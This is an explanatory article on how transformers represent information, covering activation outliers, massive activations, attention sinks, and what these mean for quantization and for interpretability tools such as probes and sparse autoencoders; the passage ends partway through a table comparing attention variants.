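# What activation outliers and rotation-based quantization reveal about how transformers represent information

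## What are directions, coordinates and quantization in a transformer?

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The numbers that training fixes are called weights, and the numbers the model computes for each text are called activations.

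In most large transformers, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and they recur at the same few positions in the activation vector or on the same few tokens. Quantization stores or computes numbers with few bits so that a model uses less memory and runs faster, and these activation outliers make it harder. Rotation-based quantization removes the outliers by changing the coordinate system so that no entry stands out, while the model still computes the same function. This offers a clue about whether transformers represent information in single entries of the vector or in patterns across many. It also matters in practice because researchers usually build tools for reading activations on the uncompressed model, while many models in use are compressed copies.

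### The residual stream

The list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every layer adds something to it:

x = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying its vector by a weight matrix, and writes to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the vector. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

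A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to average the values. An output matrix then maps the average back into the residual stream.

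An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time:

a = f(W_in x), output = W_out a

Here f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of a are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are entries in the stream. Meta's LLaMA models and their many relatives use a gated variant, in which two matrices read from the stream. The layer passes one of the results through f, then multiplies the two entry by entry. This variant has three matrices, which together with the four attention matrices make seven large matrices per block. These hold most of a model's parameters, according to *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026).

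Before each read comes a normalization step. LLaMA-style models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm:

yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

and d is the number of entries. Doubling every entry of x leaves y unchanged, so the layers always receive vectors of a similar size. (LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. Zhang and Sennrich found that models do about as well without that.) The number gᵢ is the gain, a multiplier that the model learns separately for each entry. The division depends only on the length of the vector and so treats all directions alike, whereas the gain singles out individual entries. Since the gain is a fixed multiplication, though, an engineer can absorb it into the matrix that reads next.

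### Coordinates and directions

A coordinate is one numbered entry of an activation vector. A direction is any vector of length one in the same space, and it usually mixes many coordinates.

Suppose a stream has only two coordinates, and the model represents how positive a sentence is along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and how formal it is along v = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u. A sentence with positivity 5 and formality 10 then has the activation 5u + 10v = (3, 4) + (8, −6) = (11, −2). Neither 11 nor −2 means anything by itself, but the activation's dot product with u is 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 5, the positivity, and its dot product with v is 10, the formality. If the axes were drawn along u and v instead, the same activation would be written as (5, 10). The vector and its length (√125) are the same in both descriptions.

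The linear representation hypothesis holds that real models resemble this example. The properties of the input that a model represents, its features, correspond to directions, and an activation is a weighted sum of them. In the notation of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*,

x = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + z₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The idea also fits the architecture. Every layer starts with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

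The hypothesis is almost certainly false as a claim about every feature, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this. Days of the week and months of the year are known exceptions because models place them around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The paper also notes that straight directions approximate many features well over a useful range. That approximation is enough for most of the tools in this field.

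A language model has to keep track of far more features than it has coordinates, but it can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has coordinates. Superposition means storing more features than coordinates by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which makes the features interfere with each other. For example, suppose three features are stored along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature is present with strength 1, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If two features are present with strength 1, the dot product for each is only 0.5, because the other contributes −0.5. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

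Elhage and colleagues observed this in toy models, small networks trained to compress synthetic features into too few dimensions and then recover them. With five features that were nearly always present and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features became rare, it stored extra ones, which caused some interference. It is an inference that real language models do the same, but they do have the room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k features are present at once, on the order of k² log m coordinates are enough to store m features and read each one back, approximately, with a dot product. So for a given k, the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

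Unlike anything described so far, the nonlinearity in an MLP layer gives single coordinates a special role, because it acts on them one at a time. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). Applying ReLU to the same vector's coordinates along the axes u and v from the example above, then converting back, gives (3.84, −2.88), so the choice of axes changes the computation. Researchers say that MLP neurons have a privileged basis, a coordinate system whose axes behave differently from random directions. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

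The residual stream seems to have no such basis. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. The gain is the one obvious exception, but it can be absorbed into the neighboring matrix. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) predicts from this that a feature should lie along an arbitrary direction and spread over all d coordinates, each carrying about 1/√d of its magnitude, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. In real transformers, however, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

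### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly use three tools to read or change what a model represents. In the formulas below, h is an activation vector, usually from the residual stream.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from the activation as a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property, such as true and false statements, and fit w and b so that the score separates the two groups. A probe that works shows that the information can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

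A steering vector changes behavior. The simplest recipe is a difference of means:

v = (mean of h on texts with the property) − (mean of h on texts without it)

During generation, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In a well-known case, Arditi and colleagues computed one such vector for refusal of requests. They could influence refusal both by adding the vector to the activations and by removing its direction from them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines this work.

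A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_E h + b_E), ĥ = W_D z + b_D

The code z is much longer than h but mostly zeros, σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and the columns of W_D are the dictionary. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but label the dictionary entries after training by looking at the texts that activate them.

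Yao and colleagues argue that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, because a probe measures an activation and a steering vector displaces it. Both are lists of d numbers, and people often treat them as interchangeable. Garg and colleagues show why the difference matters. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the probe that reads "cat" without error is perpendicular to "happy", so it points in a different direction from "cat".

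### Rounding to a few levels

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of levels. In uniform quantization the levels are evenly spaced. For b bits and a range centered on zero, the recipe that Ichikawa and colleagues give is

s = max|x| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), q = round(x / s), x̂ = s · q

The computer stores the whole number q and recovers the approximation x̂. The scale s is also the step between neighboring levels, so the rounding error is at most s/2. With 8 bits, q runs from −127 to 127, and with 4 bits, only from −7 to 7. Some schemes add an offset called the zero-point, commonly for activations, so that the range need not center on zero.

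The trouble lies in the maximum. One large entry sets the step for every number that shares its scale. Take four ordinary values, round them to 4 bits, and then do it again with a fifth value of 70 in the same vector:

| Original value | 4 bits, without the 70 (step 0.2) | 4 bits, with the 70 (step 10) | 8 bits, with the 70 (step 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| −0.62 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.55 |
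| 0.97 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| −1.40 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.65 |
| 70 | (absent) | 70 | 70 |

With the large entry present, 4-bit rounding turns every entry with magnitude below 5 into zero, while 8-bit rounding keeps the signs and approximate sizes. The largest entry here is 50 times the next largest. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and Hu, 2025) reports that outliers in some layers are often more than 100 times larger than typical activations. Average error can hide the resulting loss. In the 4-bit column with the outlier, the squared error is only 0.07% of the vector's squared length, because the 70 supplies nearly all of that length and is unchanged by rounding. Any feature represented in the other four coordinates is still lost.

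One remedy is to let fewer numbers share a scale. A per-tensor scale covers a whole matrix, a per-token scale covers one token's activation vector, and a per-channel scale covers one row or column of a weight matrix. Per-group scales are finer, each covering a short run of numbers, often 128. Every extra scale takes up memory, and hardware also limits which scales are practical. A matrix multiplication sums over the coordinates of the activation vector, so the hardware can apply a scale after the sum if all the coordinates share it, but not if each coordinate has its own. Activations therefore usually get one scale per token, and an outlier on one coordinate makes rounding coarser for all the others on that token.

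An experiment by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, shows how much this matters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original model's perplexity was 9.76. Plain rounding to 4-bit integers, with one scale per weight channel and one per token, raised it to 257. With a separate scale for every 16 numbers, it was 11.75.

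### Compressing weights, compressing activations

Engineers describe a scheme by its bit-widths. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

W4A16 is a weight-only scheme. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), a paper on rotation-based quantization, explains that such schemes store the weights in few bits and convert them back to higher precision just before each multiplication. No activation gets rounded, so the erasure in the table cannot happen directly. Outliers still do some harm because the error in a layer's output is the weight error times the activation, so a huge activation magnifies the rounding error of the weights it multiplies. Good weight-only methods therefore run sample text through the model to find which weights to round most carefully.

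Rounding the activations as well lets the hardware multiply in low precision, which is faster, but activation outliers then have their full effect. In *QuBLAST* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 8.51 with 8-bit weights and activations when the method first shrank the large activation coordinates and enlarged the matching weights to compensate. Without that step, the perplexity was above 1.3 million, which means the model was unusable. Liu and colleagues saw much milder damage at only 4 bits, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and on how the scales are set, and that bit-width alone is a poor predictor.

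Models are routinely compressed to save memory and run faster. Ichikawa and colleagues calculate that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need about 140 GB at 16 bits and about 35 GB at 4 bits, a difference that can determine whether the model fits on a single accelerator chip. Storing weights in fewer bits also speeds up text generation, because fetching them from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) calls weight-only quantization to 3 or 4 bits a standard deployment technique.

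Quantization matters to anyone who inspects deployed models. Suppose a safety team trains a probe to detect deception in the 16-bit model and the company then serves a 4-bit copy. The copy may score nearly as well on benchmarks, but its activations differ from those the team used to fit w and b, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that the probe still detects deception correctly.

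## What kinds of activation outlier do transformers have?

Researchers use the word "outlier" for several things. Some coordinates are fairly large on nearly every token. Some single values are thousands of times larger than the rest but occur on only one or two tokens. Other outliers appear only in the last layer, or in the queries and keys of attention heads. A model can have one kind without another, so it matters which kind a paper has measured.

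### Coordinates that are large on most tokens

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, which applies a learned gain to each coordinate and then adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates qualified, numbers 308 and 381. Zeroing the gain and bias of both throughout the model raised its loss (prediction error) from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. A copy of BERT-base from a different repository had its outliers on other coordinates, so the number 308 itself presumably has no special significance.

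*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found similar coordinates when rounding increasingly large language models to 8 bits. With one scale per matrix, rounding did little harm at 2.7 billion parameters, raising perplexity from 14.43 to 15.11. At 13 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, making the larger rounded model worse than the smaller one.

Dettmers and colleagues traced the failure to a handful of coordinates, which they called outlier features. (The more common name, outlier dimensions, avoids confusion with features in the sense of represented properties.) A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens, measured in the vectors that enter the attention matrices and the first matrix of the MLP. They chose 6 because rounding stopped hurting perplexity once they kept in 16-bit precision every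 coordinate that reached it. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier dimension.

As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens affected from 35% to 75%. The increase looked smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, which suggests that size alone doesn't drive it. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Almost every outlier dimension was either always positive or always negative.

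Dettmers and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero. When they did this in one layer at a time, just before the attention matrices, the largest attention weight that each token assigned fell on average from about 40% to about 20%. When they let the change carry through the whole model, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

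So the model relies on these values. But random coordinates are a weak control, since zeroing a small number changes the vector much less than zeroing a large one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses how an outlier dimension varies from text to text or depends only on its value being large.

### Single values that dwarf the rest

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a much rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. They call an activation in the residual stream massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. To find these activations, they ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens through each model. The table gives the results for three models (7B stands for 7 billion parameters).

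| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations per text, and they appear at the same coordinates regardless of the text's content. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token carries massive activations whatever word it is. Other models follow the pattern of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B or Mixtral. GPT-2 and MPT resemble LLaMA2-13B, while LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral.

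Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are just the most extreme cases of outlier dimensions. They applied the definition from Dettmers and colleagues to two LLaMA2 models, but also required a coordinate to qualify on more than 90 of the 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which holds massive activations.

The definitions make this result less surprising, because an outlier dimension must affect at least 6% of tokens, while a massive activation on the first of 4,096 tokens affects only about 0.02%. The check does show that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are unremarkable on most other tokens.

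In some models, the same coordinate can be both kinds of outlier. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *From Attention to Activation* that certain coordinates in GPT2-Medium are large on every token and largest on the first, but they argue that two separate phenomena are involved. When they trained a small GPT-2 with a modified softmax, the first token's share of all attention dropped from 46% to 4%, but the outlier coordinates remained.

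### How outliers change with depth

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, because no layer in between cancels them.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, followed them through the rest of the model. They looked for anything more than 1,000 times the average of its kind, and in LLaMA2-7B they found it in four places:

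- **Layer outputs.** These are the massive activations in the residual stream. They appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and fade at the end.
- **Inputs to the down-projection.** The down-projection is the MLP's output matrix, W_out, so its inputs are the neurons. Outliers occur here only in a few early and a few late layers.
- **Weights of the down-projection.** The extreme weights sit in layer 2 and in the last two layers.
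- **Attention weights.** A few tokens receive a huge share of the attention. They do so at every depth, though the share varies a lot between heads.

The four kinds of outlier match up closely. The neurons with outlier values are the ones with outlier weights, and those weights feed the residual stream coordinates that hold massive activations. Every token with an outlier neuron also has a massive activation, and about 95% of tokens with massive activations attract outlier attention. An and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in an early layer write the massive activations, which then draw attention to their tokens. In the final layers, values of the opposite sign gradually cancel the massive activations.

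Outlier patterns vary with the MLP design. OPT-6.7B, whose MLP uses a plain ReLU, has more scattered outliers than LLaMA2-13B or Mistral-7B. LLaMA3 and Falcon-7B have more pronounced neuron outliers in their deeper layers.

Outliers among neurons are also less of a puzzle than outliers in the residual stream, since neurons have a privileged basis anyway.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

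The massive activations are gone by the last layer, but that layer has other outliers. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) fed 50,000 passages of 100 words to eight models and examined the last layer's activations at the point where the model predicts the next word. They call a value extreme if it is in the top 1% of magnitudes in the layer. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over all passages is extreme, which means the coordinate has to be extreme on at least half of the passages.

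The models had between 4 outlier coordinates (OPT-13B) and 38 (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model), out of several thousand. In every model, the outlier values were more than eight standard deviations above the average magnitude, so they didn't just reflect the rank-based threshold, which always labels some values extreme.

Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, so they aren't left over from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues described. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer when they applied An and colleagues' 1,000-times criterion. They connect these coordinates to the prediction of frequent words.

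### Outliers in queries and keys

The queries, keys and values of each attention head have their own coordinates. Engineers care about outliers there because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache while it generates text, and this cache takes up a lot of memory.

*Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* examines one attention head and finds that some coordinates of the keys are exceptionally large, with fairly similar magnitudes on most tokens. The values show no such pattern. *OScaR* (2026) also reports outlier coordinates in the queries and keys, and much milder ones in the values.

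*Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) reports that a few tokens have unusually small keys on the coordinates where other tokens have large ones. These tokens are also outliers for quantization, because they don't fit the range that suits the other tokens.

The large part of a key is nearly constant, so it is easy to remove. Subtracting the average key from every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) does this subtraction, then applies a rotation to spread out the spikes that remain on particular tokens.

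Why these coordinates? Many models tell attention heads about word order with rotary position embeddings, which are unrelated to rotation-based quantization. They group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turn each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that most outliers sit in slow pairs that never complete a full turn within the model's context length, the longest text it can handle:

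θ < 2π / p_max

where θ is the angle per token and p_max is the context length. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model with 16 such pairs per head, pair 10 makes slightly more than one turn over the context and pair 11 makes less than one. The largest average magnitudes rise sharply between those two pairs, as the bound predicts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-2-7B also have outliers of this type.

The architecture treats these coordinates differently from one another, which it does not do with those of the residual stream. Jonasson also saw that in one Phi-1 head, the keys of two attention sinks (an end-of-text marker and the first newline) were close to zero on the outlier pair. The tokens with unusually small keys in other models may therefore also be attention sinks.

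### The kinds compared

| What is large | Tokens | Layers | Size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | Most tokens | All layers in large models | At least 6, and up to about 20 times other coordinates | GPT-2, GPT-J, LLaMA2 |
| Massive activation in the residual stream | The first token, and in some models delimiters and words such as "and" | From an early layer until near the end | Over 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more | LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral, Phi-2 |
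| Neuron outlier (input to the down-projection) | The same tokens as massive activations | A few early and late layers | Over 1,000 times the average | LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Falcon-7B |
| Last-layer outlier dimension | At least half of inputs | The last layer | More than 8 standard deviations above the average magnitude | Pythia, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo 2 |
| Outlier coordinate in queries and keys | Most tokens, but sometimes not attention sinks | Many heads and layers | Varies by head | Phi-1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama-2-7B |

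### Which models have massive activations?

Two later surveys tested how far the findings from LLaMA2 extend to other models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in 17 of 18 models from the GPT-2, OPT, Phi, Falcon, LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. The exception was OLMo-2-7B. Macocco and colleagues counted 24 last-layer outlier dimensions in the larger OLMo-2-13B, so the OLMo 2 family seems to have outlier dimensions without necessarily having massive activations.

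Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models that Owen and colleagues tested had no massive activations without the special marker that goes before the text. Massive activations usually occur on tokens with little meaning, but in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models they also occurred on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer models using the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and reports massive activations in 20 of 24 models. Each model's largest activation ranges from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, which is more than ten times the largest number that the standard 16-bit floating-point format can hold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reaches about 43,000. Three of the four models without massive activations belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where activations are small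 overall, although the preceding Qwen3 models reach up to 35,328.

The count of 20 is approximate, partly because Chen and colleagues compared each peak with the median of the same token's coordinates, whereas Sun and colleagues used the median over all tokens at the layer. The fourth failure, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968, but the ratio is only about 570 because the token's other coordinates are also large, with a median of 13.9. The model would probably pass Sun and colleagues' test, since 90% of the activations lie below about 1.4. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B both count as passing, although their listed peaks and medians give ratios below 1,000.

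Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, but family affects the peak more than size does. In two comparisons, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their MLP weights, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, though the models in each pair may also differ in training. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions has little effect on its massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them in mostly the same places afterwards, and in Qwen2.5 the peak stayed within about 1% at two sizes and fell by a factor of 1.4 at the third.

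Models also differ in how peak activations change with depth. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the peaks jump suddenly and then stay roughly level for many layers, as in LLaMA2. In Gemma and Qwen3.5, they grow gradually and often reach their maximum in later layers. Gemma normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer as well as the input, and Owen and colleagues suggest that this extra normalization may explain the gradual rise.

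Models that meet the same definition can also differ in how much they depend on their massive activations. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977, while OPT-6.7B's stayed at 10.99. Gemma-3-4B's rose from 6.88 to 172, but the larger Gemma-3-12B's rose only from 5.49 to 5.52. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would get much worse.

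## How do massive activations create attention sinks, and what do the sinks do?

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention without carrying relevant content. Sinks tend to form on the tokens that hold massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that two tokens in LLaMA2-7B hold massive activations and that these tokens receive most of the attention from layer 3 on, right after the massive activations appear.

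Massive activations create attention sinks by changing the direction of a token's vector. They also make the vector very long, but its length doesn't explain the sinks, because every attention layer normalizes its input before computing queries and keys.

### How a token gets a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026, not the Sun, Chen and colleagues who named massive activations in 2024) measured what each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream in Llama and Qwen models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, they report that one or two early MLP layers, which they call step-up blocks, add the extreme values. In LLaMA2-7B, the step-up block is the MLP of layer 2. Later layers typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates, so the extreme values persist until the final layers cancel them.

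The gated MLP in these models computes

output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the normalized input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU barely changes its input on the tokens that spike. If it changes nothing, each neuron is the product of two dot products with h, so coordinate k of the output is a quadratic function of h:

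y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

Here S_k is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k of this matrix is far larger than the rest. That leaves

y_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where the unit vector s is the matching eigenvector, or trigger direction. With the gain absorbed into the weights, h always has length √d. If h points in a random direction, (s · h)² is about 1 on average. If h points exactly along s, it is d, which is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. A token that happens to line up with s therefore gets an enormous output, and nearly all others get an ordinary one. The coordinates that spike share almost the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

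This derivation applies less widely than it first seemed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SiLU's input and output on the first token in six models. The two were nearly the same only in LLaMA-2-7B, where their cosine similarity was 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23.

Mao and colleagues trace the spike to a single input coordinate instead. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the step-up block's input was 8.8 on the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. On the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The researchers then fed the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved a vector's largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

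The square survives in this version. If one coordinate has a large value x, both dot products in each neuron grow in proportion to x, so their product grows as x²:

output ≈ x² (α₁ω₁ + α₂ω₂ + …)

where ωⱼ is column j of W_down scaled to length one, and αⱼ is zero for neurons that SiLU shuts off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared α's, and its column is large on just the coordinates that spike. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share the work. Some models need a large positive value on the gating coordinate and others a large negative one.

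The learned gain in the normalization step also contributes to the massive activation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation arises, the first token's vector is concentrated on coordinates with large gains, so it leaves the normalization step much longer than the other tokens' vectors. When they removed that step, the massive activation shrank but did not disappear. When they removed the MLP instead, large values still appeared but faded in later layers.

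The first token matches the trigger because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself. Each attention layer then multiplies its vector by a matrix that is the same for every prompt, which moves the vector toward the trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry in the first position and found that at least 98% of entries became spike tokens in all seven models. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The entries that spiked in the first position rarely did so later in a text. Periods and newlines can spike elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so those layers transform them in nearly the same way as a first token.

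### How the spike attracts attention

Without the gain, RMSNorm turns a vector x into √d · x / ‖x‖, so no entry can exceed √d, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. The four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues listed for that model are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They look like one pair from each of two tokens, since 2,622 / 1,547 and 802 / 477 are both about 1.7. Normalization turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5, and the second into 55.0 and 32.7. An entry of 0.2, the median magnitude, becomes 0.004 on the first token and 0.014 on the second.

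Two tokens whose spikes differ by a factor of three thus enter the attention layer with nearly the same vector, which is close to zero on all but two coordinates. Almost nothing else that the tokens' vectors contained reaches the layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that the vectors of different spike tokens point in different directions before the step-up block and in nearly the same direction after it.

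When only two entries of the normalized vector matter, the token's key is a fixed mixture of two columns of the key matrix, regardless of the text. A head can therefore learn queries that have a high dot product with this key. In LLaMA2-7B, many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while those for the spike tokens are slightly positive. The softmax amplifies these gaps. If 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −3 and the sink has a score of 2, the sink gets about 60% of the attention.

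An and colleagues located the match in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B. There the queries and the sink's key are both large on coordinates 58 and 122 of the head. (In the usual LLaMA code, these two form a slow rotary pair, the kind on which Jonasson found most outliers in queries and keys.)

Not every head becomes a sink head. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a head becomes one when ordinary queries lie closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys, which requires enough coordinates in the head to keep the sink's key apart from the others. They tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads in which some token in the first half of the text gets more than 30% of the attention on average. The ratio was 46.0% with 32 heads of 128 coordinates each, but 11.0% when the same total number of coordinates was split into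 512 heads of 8.

### What the sink does for the model

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that the sink supplies a constant. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the activations to their average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. So the model needs these activations, but their values don't have to vary from text to text.

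They also split each attention output into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly the same at every position and similar across prompts, so it works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its result. On this view, the model stores the constant on the first token because every later token can attend to it, and on delimiters because overwriting them loses little information.

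If a head needs a constant, giving it one directly should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this by giving every head one extra key k′ and value v′, which are learned parameters and belong to no token:

output = p₁v₁ + … + pₜvₜ + p′v′

The softmax runs over all t + 1 scores, so p′ takes weight away from the real tokens. Three small GPT-2 models were each trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three predicted text equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra keys.

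Three other designs failed to remove massive activations. One added a learned constant v′ to each head's output. Its failure is hard to explain with the bias theory, because the design should have worked if the model needed only a constant.

A second theory starts from the fact that softmax weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add still has to put its attention somewhere. If it attends to a token with a small value vector, its output is small, and it has effectively done nothing. An and colleagues found that sink tokens do have unusually small value vectors in most heads and layers. With a share p of the attention on the sink, the output is

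output = p · v_sink + (1 − p) · (average of the other values)

The bias theory emphasizes the first term, while An and colleagues focus on the factor 1 − p, which lets the model control how much context each token takes in. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink's share of attention ranges from about 20% to 95%.

They compared the theories by training five small GPT-2 models:

| Attention variant | Massive activations |
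|---|---|
| Standard | Yes |
| Adds a fixed constant to the output | Yes |
| Adds a constant whose weight depends on the query | Yes |
| Extra key and value inside the softmax | No |
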